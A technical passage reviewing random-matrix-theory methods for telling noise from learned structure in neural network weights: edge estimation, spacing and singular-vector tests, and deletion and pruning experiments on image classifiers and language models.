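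Both methods are more reproducible than fitting by eye, which *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* relied on for large networks. For one layer of the image model InceptionV3, placing the edge of the squared singular values near 5 gave a terrible fit, while an edge near 10 gave a reasonable outline but greatly overestimated the bulk's variance.

### Comparing the two methods

Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (December 2025) compared BEMA with Gaussian broadening in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*. They trained a fully connected network and versions of the convolutional networks LeNet and AlexNet to classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. All the networks started from Glorot weights and trained for 30 epochs with plain stochastic gradient descent.

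Their measure estimates how closely the singular vectors above a threshold match those of the true signal. They use Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formula and the estimated σ to compute each vector's squared overlap, then average the overlaps, weighting each vector by how far its singular value is above the threshold. A result of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Layer and dataset | Singular values | Above the BEMA threshold | Above the broadening threshold | Measure (BEMA, broadening) |
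|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, layer 1, MNIST | 1,024 | 51 | 47 | 0.909, 0.906 |
| Fully connected network, layer 1, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 226 | 260 | 0.969, 0.971 |
| LeNet, convolutional layer 2, MNIST | 250 | 28 | 28 | 0.885, 0.840 |
| LeNet, fully connected layer 1, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 138 | 117 | 0.963, 0.960 |
| AlexNet, fully connected layer 2, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 10 | 10 | 0.942, 0.941 |

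The scores were nearly the same in most layers, and Nishikawa and colleagues concluded that the choice of method makes no substantial difference to the simplified matrix, which keeps only the values above the threshold. For a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, simplifying every layer gave an accuracy of 76.3% with either method. When they varied how many singular values a layer kept, the measure's average correlations with test accuracy were between 0.85 and 0.93.

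This is reasonable evidence that both methods work for compression, where the largest singular values matter most. It is much weaker evidence that either method puts the edge in the right place. The score depends on the same estimate of σ that it is meant to test, and a lower estimate makes every observed singular vector look more accurate. As the estimate approaches zero, the score approaches 1 for any matrix. The published results are consistent with this, since in every layer where the two methods counted different numbers of signals, the one that counted more scored at least as high.

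The CIFAR-10 layers also fit BEMA's main assumption poorly. In the fully connected network's first layer, 22% of the singular values lay above the BEMA threshold, and in LeNet's first fully connected layer, 28% did. BEMA discards only the top 20%, so it estimated σ partly from values that it then classed as signal. If 22% of the values really are signal, the median of the whole spectrum is higher than the median of the noise, since only 36% of the noise lies above it. BEMA would then overestimate σ and miss weaker signals. A simulation with planted spikes and a known σ would test the threshold better, because the true answer would not depend on the estimate.

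### Noise that is stronger in some rows

Using a single σ also means assuming that the noise is equally strong throughout the matrix, which is doubtful for attention layers. These layers let a language model combine information from different words, using many units called heads that work in parallel. Software usually stores all the heads in one matrix. In LLaMA-2-7B, the matrix that computes the "queries" has 4,096 rows, 128 for each of 32 heads. Dewage and colleagues found that unusually large weights in such matrices form horizontal bands that correspond to particular heads.

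Suppose the entries of this matrix are independent noise, with σ = 3 in one head and σ = 1 in the others. The deformed Marchenko–Pastur law then gives a bulk that ends at 1.96 and a second group of 128 singular values between 2.69 and 3.68. A plain Marchenko–Pastur law with the same average variance ends at 2.24, so a researcher using it would count 128 outliers in a matrix of pure noise. Shuffling all the entries gives the same wrong edge because it spreads the large entries over every row.

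Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, propose flipping the sign of each entry with probability one half instead of shuffling the entries. Every entry keeps its size and position, so the noise in each row keeps its strength, but the random signs break up any pattern spread over many entries. In one of their examples, with a single true component and uneven noise, shuffling found eleven components and sign flips found one. Like shuffling, however, sign flips preserve the total variance, so they don't prevent shadowing. In the example layer with twenty strong spikes, they would also put the edge at about 2.06.

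Other remedies change the formula for the noise. Dobriban and Owen measure the variance of each column and compute the edge of the matching deformed law without any random draws (if the variance differs between rows, one would transpose the matrix first). Ke and colleagues assume that the variances follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, and fit its mean and spread to the middle of the spectrum. For attention, it may be simplest to analyze each head separately, as a 128 by 4,096 matrix with its own σ.

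All of these remedies treat the differences in variance as part of the noise. But one head may have larger weights than another because of what it learned, and a baseline that copies those differences cannot detect this.

### Turning a convolution into a matrix

A convolutional layer raises a further problem because its weights do not form a matrix. It has a small square filter for every pair of input and output channels. A layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 by 3 filters has 589,824 weights. A researcher can arrange them as a 2,304 by 256 matrix, with one column per output channel, or as a 768 by 768 matrix, with one side of the filter in the rows and the other in the columns.

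If the weights are noise with a standard deviation of 1, the singular values run from 32 to 64 in the first arrangement (the tall matrix) and from 0 to about 55 in the second (the square one). The detection threshold depends only on the number of weights and their variance, so it is about 27.7 in both. But a single spike in the tall matrix can become up to three spikes in the square one, with the same total squared strength. For example, a spike of strength 40 could split into three of strength 23, each below the threshold. The signal would then produce an outlier in the tall matrix but none in the square one.

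Outlier counts for convolutional layers are comparable only if the researchers arranged the weights into a matrix in the same way. Nishikawa and colleagues also caution against arrangements that make the matrix too small, because the random-matrix formulas are less accurate for small matrices.

### How far beyond the edge is far enough

Even with the right σ, the largest singular value of pure noise varies from one random draw to the next. These fluctuations follow the Tracy–Widom distribution, named after Craig Tracy and Harold Widom. Ke and colleagues use it to add a margin to the edge. In the notation used here, a squared singular value counts as an outlier if it exceeds

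σ² [(1 + 1/√A)² + t · p^(−2/3) · A^(1/6) · (1 + 1/√A)^(4/3)],

where t depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm. It is about 0.45 for a 10% risk, which Ke and colleagues recommend for most uses, and 0.98 for a 5% risk. For the example layer, these put the threshold for the singular value itself at 1.664 and 1.666, barely above the edge at 1.663.

If each of 200 weight matrices in a large model has a 10% risk of a false alarm, about 20 will show an outlier by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm in the whole model below 5%, a researcher can apply the Bonferroni correction and test each matrix at 5% / 200 = 0.025%. This raises t to about 3.9 and the threshold for the example layer to about 1.678.

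Sign flips can reach the same level without the Tracy–Widom formula. Hong and colleagues show that if the trained matrix's largest singular value must exceed those of all T flipped copies, the risk of a false alarm is at most 1/(T + 1). This holds for matrices of any size, as long as the noise entries are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Testing 200 matrices at 0.025% each takes 3,999 flipped copies per matrix, or about 800,000 in total. This is a lot of computation, even though only the largest singular value of each copy is needed.

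Dobriban and Owen suggest a fixed margin instead, such as requiring an outlier to be 5% larger than anything expected from noise. Applied to singular values, this margin puts the threshold for the example layer at 1.746. False alarms become very unlikely, but the test misses a spike of strength 1, whose outlier lies at 1.707.

Even the strict correction for 200 matrices moves the threshold by only 0.015, while the twenty strong spikes moved the fitted edge by 0.39. Underestimating σ by only 1% also outweighs the correction. It lowers the fitted edge to about 1.646, which leaves about two noise values above the edge in each layer of this size, or about 400 false outliers over 200 such layers. A count of outliers is therefore more convincing if it changes little when σ is raised or lowered by a few percent.

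## Comparing singular values and singular vectors with the baseline

A fitted baseline lets researchers check three features of a trained weight matrix: the overall density of its singular values, the gaps between neighbouring singular values, and the entries of its singular vectors. The last two checks come from nuclear physics. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow applied all three checks to trained image classifiers in 2022.

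### The overall density

The density of the singular values shows outliers, a change in the noise scale and a stretched bulk, but not a rotation of the singular vectors. A good fit is also weaker evidence of plain noise if the fitted curve is flexible. In the strict Marchenko–Pastur law, σ and the shape of the matrix determine both edges. Thamm and colleagues instead took the lower edge from the smallest observed singular value and adjusted the upper edge and σ separately. They interpret the extra parameter as an estimate of how much of the spectrum still follows the law, but it also lets their curve fit a bulk that the strict law would not.

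### The gaps between singular values

The gap between the eigenvalues of a symmetric 2 by 2 matrix is √((x₁ − x₂)² + 4x₃²), as shown earlier. Suppose the entries are Gaussian and the diagonal ones have twice the variance of x₃. Then x₁ − x₂ and 2x₃ are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, and the gap is the distance from the origin to a random point in a plane. Dividing by the average gap gives the Wigner surmise,

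P(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4).

This formula is also very accurate for large random matrices, including the singular values of rectangular ones. The gaps between points scattered independently on a line have the density e^(−s) instead, known as Poisson statistics. The two densities differ most for small gaps. Under the Wigner surmise, 0.8% of gaps are shorter than a tenth of the average, compared with 9.5% under Poisson statistics.

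Gaps between singular values are shorter where the values are crowded, so the spectrum needs "unfolding" before the comparison. Unfolding replaces each singular value ν with F(ν), the number of singular values below ν according to a smooth density curve, so that the average gap is about 1 everywhere. Thamm and colleagues computed the smooth curve by Gaussian broadening with a window of 15.

A simpler method divides the smaller of two neighbouring gaps by the larger, so that the local density cancels out. *Random matrix theory of integrability-to-chaos transition* (2026) gives the densities of this ratio r as

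2/(1 + r)² for Poisson statistics, and (27/4)(r + r²)/(1 + r + r²)^(5/2) for random matrices.

The average ratio is about 0.39 for Poisson statistics and 0.53 for random matrices.

Neither method looks further than the nearest neighbours. The number variance does, by measuring how much the count of unfolded singular values varies between intervals of length l. For independent points, it equals l. For random matrices, it grows only logarithmically, roughly as

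(2/π²)(ln(2πl) + 0.577 + 1 − π²/8).

In intervals that hold ten values on average, the variance of the number of values is 10 for independent points and about 0.9 for a random matrix. Intervals much longer than the broadening window are uninformative, because the smooth curve already follows the data at that scale.

### Why structured matrices pass the spacing test

Physicists value spacing statistics because they are universal. *Universality of local spectral statistics of random matrices* (Erdős and Yau, 2011) reviews proofs that, for large classes of random matrices, these statistics depend only on the symmetry of the matrix, such as whether it is real and symmetric, and not on the distribution of its entries. This helps physicists model a nucleus whose details are unknown, but it is a drawback when trying to distinguish noise from structure.

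Landon and Yau (2015), in *Convergence of local statistics of Dyson Brownian motion*, show that adding even very weak Gaussian noise to a fixed symmetric matrix makes the gaps between neighboring eigenvalues behave like those of pure noise. The overall density of the eigenvalues still depends on the fixed matrix, because it follows the free convolution of the two parts. *Bulk universality for deformed Wigner matrices* (2014) extends this kind of result to non-Gaussian noise, and Kevin Yang (2017), in *Local Correlation and Gap Statistics under Dyson Brownian Motion for Covariance Matrices*, proves a similar result for rectangular matrices. The main condition is that the fixed part's singular values are neither too crowded nor too sparse in the region of interest.

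For example, suppose we add noise with σ = 0.1 to a fixed 1,000 by 1,000 matrix whose singular values are evenly spaced between 1 and 2, so that every gap is 0.001. The noise moves each singular value by roughly σ/√1,000 ≈ 0.003, or three gaps, which is enough to erase the original spacing. The matrix would then pass the spacing test, even though noise contributes only 0.4% of its total squared size.

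Conversely, a purely random matrix can fail the spacing test. Thamm and colleagues filled the diagonals of 100 matrices with independent Gaussian numbers, left the other entries at zero, and rearranged them into one 60,000 by 600 matrix. The gaps between its singular values followed Poisson statistics. The test therefore detects whether neighbouring singular values have mixed with each other, and even a little dense noise is enough to mix them.

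Some of that noise can come from training itself. Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch of examples, which adds a random error to the update. In *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024) show that these errors push eigenvalues apart. They trained 7,500 small restricted Boltzmann machines (two-layer networks that learn a probability distribution) on a target with several pairs of equal eigenvalues. In the trained machines, the two eigenvalues in each pair ended up slightly apart, with gaps that followed the Wigner surmise. The average gap grew with the square root of the ratio of learning rate to batch size. A matrix can therefore pass the test even if training has changed its starting weights.

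In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) tested the gaps between neighboring eigenvalues on trained weights. One network learned to classify handwritten digits from correct labels and reached 98.3% test accuracy. Another memorized shuffled labels and scored 9.9%, about chance. In the first layer, 6.4% of the eigenvalues of WᵀW were outliers in the network trained on correct labels, compared with 76% in the one trained on shuffled labels. The average gap ratio was 0.53 in both, the same as before training, and Loftus calls it "the wrong observable" for weight matrices. His explanation is that training changes the weights only slightly relative to the size of the matrix, which is hard to reconcile with 76% outliers. The theorems on structure plus noise offer a better explanation because they allow the structured part to be large, though they assume that the noise is independent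 of it.

### The entries of singular vectors

A Gaussian noise matrix has no preferred directions, so each of its singular vectors points in a uniformly random direction. The vector's entries are very nearly Gaussian with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 1/√q for a right singular vector with q entries. Physicists call this the Porter–Thomas distribution.

The usual check is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of the observed entries and that of the Gaussian. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the vector is random. The standard test assumes independent entries, but the entries of a singular vector are slightly dependent because their squares must add up to 1. Staats and colleagues (2022) corrected for this by simulating 50,000 random unit vectors and using their differences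 from the Gaussian as the reference. They also averaged the p-values of neighbouring singular vectors. For pure noise, these averages vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

The inverse participation ratio, the sum of the fourth powers of a unit vector's entries, is a second check. It is about 3/q for a random vector with q entries and 1 for a vector with a single nonzero entry. With q = 512, a random vector has a ratio of about 0.006, while a vector concentrated on 20 entries has a ratio of at least 0.05.

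These checks can detect a direction that relies on a few units or whose entries have a clearly nonzero mean, but not a learned direction that is spread over all the units in no particular pattern. For example, if a network learned to respond to one randomly chosen direction, the checks could not distinguish that direction from noise.

### The Leipzig group's results on image classifiers

Thamm and colleagues ran the spacing test on 22 weight matrices. They trained three copies of the classifier with 512 units per hidden layer, a larger version with 1,024 units in its first hidden layer, and a small convolutional network, all on CIFAR-10. They also downloaded AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, which are image models trained on ImageNet.

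None of the matrices failed at the 5% level, and the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.99. Thamm and colleagues also fitted the Brody distribution, which has a parameter β that is 0 for Poisson statistics and 1 for the Wigner surmise. The fitted values ranged from 0.79 to 1.04. Although 18 of the 22 were below 1, most of the differences from 1 were within the margin of error. The number variance grew logarithmically in the trained layers they examined, much as it had before training.

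The agreement is impressive, but the test isn't very sensitive in a layer of this size. With 511 gaps, it rejects the Wigner surmise at the 5% level only if the observed cumulative distribution differs from the predicted one by at least about 0.06. The Poisson and Wigner cumulative distributions differ by at most 0.216, so more than a quarter of the gaps would have to be Poisson before the test would typically reject.

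The singular vectors gave a clearer result. In the fully connected layers, most vectors looked Gaussian, and those that didn't mostly belonged to the largest singular values. In the small convolutional network, one layer also had non-Gaussian vectors at the smallest singular values, but this result is less reliable because the matrix had a rank of only 300. Thamm and colleagues say only that most of the spectrum is random. The 2022 follow-up reports that 14.3% of the singular vectors in the first layer of the larger fully connected network departed from the random baseline.

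They also compared three ways of training the 512-unit network, using a scaling factor on its output to make training lazier or richer (with more feature learning). The results are for the second hidden layer.

| Training | Test accuracy | Density | Gaps | Singular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 52.7% | Many large outliers | Match | Depart at both ends of the spectrum |
| Typical | 55.2% | Some large outliers | Match | Depart at the largest singular values |
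| Lazy | 50.4% | Almost unchanged Marchenko–Pastur law | Match | Match throughout |

Only the density and the singular vectors distinguish the three cases. Thamm and colleagues suggest using them to estimate how lazily each layer has trained.

### Where memorized labels are stored

In the follow-up study, Staats and colleagues shuffled 0%, 40% or 100% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and trained the larger fully connected network until it fitted every training label. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 57.0%, 40.6% and 10.3%, respectively. A network can learn a rule that links most pictures of ships to the label "ship", but it has to memorize a ship labelled "frog" as an exception.

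In the first hidden layer of the network trained on clean labels, the singular vectors departed from Gaussian statistics above a singular value of about 2.3, close to the edge of the fitted Marchenko–Pastur bulk near 2. Shuffling 40% of the labels barely changed the p-values for the largest singular values, so it would be hard to tell from the vectors alone that this network had memorized thousands of wrong labels. Shuffling all the labels raised the p-values somewhat.

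Staats and colleagues located the memorized labels by deleting singular values, smallest first, and measuring accuracy on the training images. In a layer of the small convolutional network, accuracy fell sharply after they deleted about 90% of the singular values when the labels were clean, but after only about 30% when the labels were fully shuffled. They concluded that the largest singular values store the general rule and the intermediate ones store the exceptions. This makes sense because the exceptions share no pattern, so memorizing them takes many separate small changes instead of a few large ones.

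If the exceptions sit in the middle of the spectrum, deleting that part should make the network forget them and do better on new images. To test this, the researchers chose how much to delete from each layer by checking accuracy on 2,000 held-out images, then measured accuracy on 8,000 others. They also used the earlier outlier formula to lower the remaining large singular values, correcting for inflation by noise.

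With 40% of labels shuffled, deleting about 90% of the singular values raised test accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels. Combining deletion with the correction raised accuracy by an average of about one point at 20% label noise and several points at higher noise levels, with a maximum gain of about six points.

When Staats and colleagues trained the same network for 500 epochs instead of 100, filtering no longer helped at any noise level. They suggest that the longer training had mixed the rule and the exceptions in the spectrum. For VGG19, filtering the first two layers added 0.3 points on the images used for tuning but nothing on the test images.

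### Does a bulk that passes hold no information?

From tests like these, Thamm and colleagues conclude that "the majority of the weight matrix does not contain relevant information". A later workshop abstract, *Random matrix theory analysis of neural network weight matrices*, states more cautiously that major parts of the weights remain random. The stronger conclusion requires both that a bulk which passes the tests is random and that a random bulk holds no information.

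*Sign Lock-In* (Sakai and Ichikawa, 2026) provides independent evidence for the first step. Sakai and Ichikawa kept only the signs of the weights in three pretrained networks, including a small language model, and the singular values of these sign matrices were almost the same as those of matrices filled by coin tosses. They also tracked the signs while training another language model and found that most weights kept their starting sign. Comparing the trained weights with the starting ones gives much stronger evidence of leftover randomness than any test on the trained matrix alone. However, this comparison covers only the signs, and the sizes of the weights had noticeably more structure.

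Passing the spacing test adds little to this comparison. Thamm and colleagues subtracted the starting weights from the trained weights in their lazy network, leaving only what training changed. The gaps between the singular values of this difference also followed the Wigner surmise, even though their density did not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law and the singular vectors for the largest singular values were not Gaussian.

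The vector test is more informative, but the bulk vectors are not quite what pure noise would produce, and many of their p-values in the 2022 study were too high. Staats and colleagues explain that the entries of the strongest learned vectors have a nonzero mean. All other singular vectors must be perpendicular to these, which pushes their means unusually close to zero and makes them look more Gaussian than chance would. Even the bulk therefore contains a slight trace of what the network learned. The researchers reproduced the effect by adding a matrix of rank ten to pure noise, which raised the average p-value from 0.5 to 0.71.

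The second step fails in several cases. The clearest is that of memorized labels, because Staats and colleagues describe the intermediate singular vectors that store them as random. It also fails for the lazy network, whose second hidden layer passed every test, even though restoring that layer's starting weights lowered the network's accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%. Thamm and colleagues take this to mean that the layer may carry very little information. But eight points is a substantial loss, and it came from undoing a change that none of the tests on the full matrix detected. They recommend testing the difference from the starting weights instead, which does reveal the change.

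A network can also depend on a bulk that training never changed. In an appendix to their 2024 paper on transformers, Staats and colleagues trained one classifier normally, which reached 53.5% accuracy, and another with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, which reached 46%. They then deleted singular values from those two layers until 80% of their total was gone. The normal network still scored 50%, but the frozen one fell to chance, because its later layers had learned to work with the random outputs of the first two.

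Deletion experiments, not the spacing or vector tests, suggest that much of the bulk is dispensable in the normally trained image classifiers. In transformers, even the smallest singular values can matter (see the next section). Dewage and colleagues therefore treat their Marchenko–Pastur edge as a diagnostic, not as proof that everything below it is noise.

### Running the three tests on one layer

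1. Prepare the controls. Generate about ten noise matrices with the same shape and fitted σ as the layer, and run every later step on them too. If the starting weights are available, also test the difference between the trained and starting weights, after removing any shrinkage from weight decay.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition, compare the density with the fitted baseline, and list the outliers.
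3. Leave out the outliers and a few values at each edge of the bulk. Compute the average ratio of neighbouring gaps, which should be about 0.53. With 500 singular values, chance alone moves it by about 0.01.
4. Test the entries of each singular vector against a Gaussian distribution, using simulated unit vectors as the reference. Average the p-values over neighbouring vectors and look for values well above 0.5 as well as below it. Do this for the left and right vectors separately, because a learned direction may stand out on only one side.

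| Density | Gaps | Singular vectors | What the pattern means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits | Wigner | Gaussian | The tests find no structure. The layer may be untouched, lazily trained, or full of learned directions that look random. |
| Fits, with outliers | Wigner | Only the outliers' vectors depart | A few strong directions, probably learned. The bulk may still hold weaker ones. |
| Fits, with outliers | Wigner | All Gaussian | Either learned directions spread evenly over the units, or a value of σ that is too low. |
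| Bulk has the wrong shape | Wigner | Mostly Gaussian | Many weak learned directions, or noise whose strength differs between rows or columns. |
| Fits | Wigner | Some bulk vectors depart | Training may have changed directions without changing the singular values much. |
| Any | Close to Poisson | Any | The matrix may consist of many separate blocks or be nearly diagonal. Check how the weights were arranged before looking for learning. |

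## Removing parts of the spectrum to see what they do

The tests in the previous section can show where a trained matrix departs from the random baseline, but not whether the network uses those parts of its spectrum. To find out, researchers delete part of the spectrum and measure how much worse the network performs.

### How a removal experiment works

1. Compute W = USVᵀ and choose a group of singular values, such as the outliers.
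2. Set them to zero in S, keep U and V, and multiply the three matrices back together.
3. Measure the network's loss with the rebuilt matrix in place, without any further training.
4. Go back to the original matrix and delete a control group from another part of the spectrum. The control should contain either the same number of singular values or the same share of the squared norm (the sum of all the squared singular values).

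Deleting a singular value ν, with left and right singular vectors u and v, removes ν(v·x)u from the layer's output for an input x. The mean squared size of this change is ν² times the mean square of v·x, so it depends on the inputs as well as on ν. For example, deleting a singular value of 0.3 produces a mean squared change of 9 if the mean square of v·x is 100, while deleting a singular value of 1.5 produces a mean squared change of 2.25 if the mean square of v·x is 1.

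The control matters because singular values vary widely in size. In a square matrix of pure noise, the largest tenth of the singular values holds 31% of the squared norm, and the smallest tenth holds less than 0.1%. In a matrix four times as tall as it is wide, the shares are 19% and 3%. Deleting the largest values will therefore usually do the most damage, even in an untrained matrix. Matching the squared norm removes this bias, but it means comparing the deletion of a few large directions with the deletion of hundreds of small ones. Running both controls is safest.

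Dewage and colleagues matched their deletions by the number of singular values removed. In the language model Mistral-7B, they deleted all 112,458 singular values above their edge from the attention matrices. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions, fell from 81.4% to 25.6%, which is about chance. In LLaMA-2-7B, deleting as many bulk values as there were outliers lowered accuracy only from 76.0% to 71.0%. But these are different models, and the outliers in Mistral's query matrices hold 87.5% of the squared norm on average, so deleting the entire bulk of those matrices would remove only 12.5% on average.

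The result also depends on what the researchers measure. When they deleted 139,423 bulk values from LLaMA-1-7B, it lost 0.7 of its 51 points above chance on HellaSwag, but 6.0 of its 10.2 on the knowledge test MMLU. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) uses a gentler intervention, moving all of a matrix's singular values towards or away from their geometric mean. A change that helps one family of tasks may harm another, so an average score can hide both effects.

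The bulk was most important in the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, which have 1,024 singular values each. Deleting about 219 bulk values per matrix lowered MMLU from 66.0% to 25.4%, again about chance. The shares that Dewage and colleagues report imply that these values held roughly 15% of the squared norm. In the attention-output matrices, deleting bulk values that held about 8% of the squared norm lowered MMLU by only 5.4 points.

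### Comparing singular vectors with the data

In their 2024 paper on transformers, Staats and colleagues looked for learned directions in the pretrained language models BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, the query and key matrices determine which other words a word draws on, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the attention-output matrix combines the results. An up-projection then maps the output to a longer list of numbers, and a down-projection maps that list back to the original length.

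In all three models, the query matrices had larger outliers than the attention-output matrices, which stayed much closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law. Staats and colleagues interpret this as stronger feature learning in the query matrices. To check, they compared the singular vectors with each layer's activation covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the layer's input vary together over many passages of text. For each right singular vector vₖ, they found the best match among the eigenvectors fⱼ of this matrix,

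Oₖ = maxⱼ |vₖ · fⱼ|.

For unrelated directions, this overlap would be about 0.12 in 768 dimensions and 0.06 in 4,096.

One of BERT's up-projection matrices, 3,072 by 768 like the earlier example, had outliers at both ends of its spectrum. The overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends and was much lower in between. Llama's query matrix at the same depth had high overlap for its few large outliers. Pythia's attention-output matrix at that depth had no outliers and no significant overlap.

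Pythia's developers saved its weights throughout training, so Staats and colleagues could also see when the overlaps appeared. There were none at the start. After 1,000 updates, the largest singular values of every type of matrix had a clear overlap, though the attention-output matrix later lost its overlap. The overlaps for the smallest singular values of the up- and down-projections appeared mostly late in training. This timing is good evidence that training created the overlaps.

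Some singular values below the fitted lower edge may be ordinary noise, because Staats and colleagues set σ from the variance of all the entries, which strong spikes inflate. In the earlier example with twenty strong spikes, this would raise the fitted lower edge from 0.554 to 0.685 and put about 65 ordinary noise values below it. The overlaps do not depend on the edge, so they are better evidence than a count of small outliers. However, Oₖ does not take into account the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. A high overlap could mean that the layer suppresses a direction along which its inputs vary a lot, or that it responds weakly to one along which they hardly vary. Deleting the direction would matter only in the first case.

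### Removing one decile at a time

Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix into deciles. They deleted one decile from every matrix of a given type, such as the query matrices, and measured the increase in perplexity on a collection of books. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

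Deleting the largest decile of singular values did great damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller deciles did steadily less damage. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall, as their spectra suggested, but deleting their largest singular values still hurt the model. The model could therefore depend on a matrix whose spectrum was close to the baseline.

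In the up- and down-projections, deleting the smallest decile of singular values raised perplexity more than deleting a decile from the middle of the spectrum. Squared norm alone would predict the opposite, since the smallest decile has the least. Staats and colleagues repeat the finding in their NeurIPS 2025 version, where deleting the values that depart from the baseline raises perplexity far more than deleting bulk values. They ran the removals only on BERT and Pythia, so the evidence for Llama is limited to the overlaps.

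Small singular values are easier to recognize in rectangular matrices. In a square matrix, the noise has singular values down to zero, so no singular value can fall below the noise. Pythia's up- and down-projections have an aspect ratio of 4, which puts the lower edge of the noise at σ/2. Training can weaken a direction relative to the others by pushing its singular value visibly below this edge.

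However, if training lowered a singular value from 0.8 to 0.3, setting it to zero lowers it further instead of undoing the change. The deletion shows that the model needs the remaining 0.3, but not that it benefits from the reduction. A more direct test would be to raise the small outliers back into the bulk and see whether the loss increases.

In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) found that small singular values also matter in the unembedding, the matrix that turns a language model's final internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, Xu changed this state along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. The changes along these directions moved the scores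 less than the random changes did, but they changed the loss several times as much on average.

This happens because predictions depend mainly on the differences between the scores of a few leading candidates. If "cup" and "glass" are the two likely next words, a small change in the difference between their scores can reverse the prediction, while a much larger change spread over thousands of unlikely words has almost no effect. The smallest singular directions account for a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates. Xu also found that deleting the unembedding's smallest singular directions changes the scores less than a random deletion does, but raises the loss more.

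A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu compared the directions with random ones, not with a Marchenko–Pastur baseline. The study therefore shows that small singular values can be important, but not that a departure from the baseline would have identified them.

### Random directions that the network needs

Staats and colleagues also tested whether a network can do without directions that look random. They trained two copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier with three weight matrices of 512 singular values each. The copy they trained normally reached 53% accuracy, compared with 44% for a copy they trained lazily. For lazy training, they multiplied the network's output scores by 15 before converting them to probabilities and divided the loss by 15², so that tiny changes to the weights were enough to fit the data.

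They then deleted singular values from all three matrices, smallest first. Deleting the smallest 20% barely affected the normal network but significantly reduced the lazy network's accuracy. As a fraction of its starting value, the lazy network's accuracy stayed lower than the normal network's until 90% of the singular values were gone and both networks were close to guessing. A comparison with the baseline would have classified most of these directions as noise.

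Some of this fragility may come from how the lazy network was set up. It learns by making small corrections to its initial random output, so even a modest disturbance to that output can outweigh what it learned. The frozen-layer experiment from the previous section does not have this problem, yet its network with two random layers also fell to chance after a cut that lowered a fully trained network's accuracy by only a few points.

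The difference makes sense because a random layer spreads information about its input over all its directions. Removing the smallest singular values of a random 512 by 512 matrix until the sum of its singular values has fallen by 80% leaves only about 49 directions. Training concentrates the useful information in a few strong directions, which survive this removal.

The frozen layers show that a layer can look random and still be necessary. They also show that severe damage in a removal experiment does not prove that the deleted directions were learned.

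### Before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task, lets researchers compare the same weights before and after learning. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and deleted one decile of singular values from every matrix except the embeddings. In one version of the experiment they deleted the decile before fine-tuning, and in the other they deleted it afterwards.

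Deleting the largest decile lowered accuracy whether it was done before or after fine-tuning. Deleting the smallest decile before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the variation between five training runs, but deleting it afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. According to the 2025 version by Staats and colleagues, the smallest decile can become the third most influential of the ten after fine-tuning.

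Staats and colleagues use this result to reconcile two earlier studies. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their models before compressing them and found small singular values essential. Sharma and colleagues deleted small singular values without further fine-tuning and found that performance sometimes improved. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values. They warn that deleting these values from an aligned model (one trained to behave as its developers intend) could undo the alignment, though their experiment on BoolQ does not test this.

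Another explanation for the reversal is that fine-tuning can repair the damage in a model that has already lost its smallest decile, but not in a model that loses it afterwards. The reversal would then occur even if fine-tuning spread its changes evenly over the spectrum. Fine-tuning the second model again after the deletion would help separate the two explanations. The Pythia results also show that small singular values can matter in a model that has not been fine-tuned.

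A cleaner way to isolate learning is to delete singular values from the change in the weights. *Shortcuts in the Tail* does this for three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four classification tasks. It takes the difference ΔW between the fine-tuned and original weights, keeps only its largest singular values, and adds the result back to the original weights. The aim is to make the models rely less on shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general.

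Such shortcuts cause an accuracy gap between groups of examples. This gap shrank in every combination of model and task, by up to a factor of five, while overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The small singular values of ΔW therefore held something unwanted that the models had learned. Random numbers from before fine-tuning cannot explain this, because ΔW does not contain them. But a direction with a small singular value in ΔW may have a larger one in the full weight matrix, so the result doesn't show where in the trained spectrum the shortcuts lie.

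### Pruning with the Marchenko–Pastur edge

Pruning sets part of a network's weights to zero to make it smaller or faster. It is a practical test of the random baseline, because a good estimate of what is noise should also indicate what can go. Berlyand and colleagues tested this on ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images by cutting them into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It starts with 85.11% accuracy on ImageNet. They compared four ways of choosing what to remove:

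- Magnitude pruning removes the individual weights closest to zero and ignores the spectrum.
- Direct removal fits a Marchenko–Pastur law to each matrix and removes or thins out the part of the matrix below the upper edge.
- Sparsify–estimate–restore (SER) first removes too many weights, then puts back the most useful ones. The fit determines how much each layer can lose, so layers that look random lose more.
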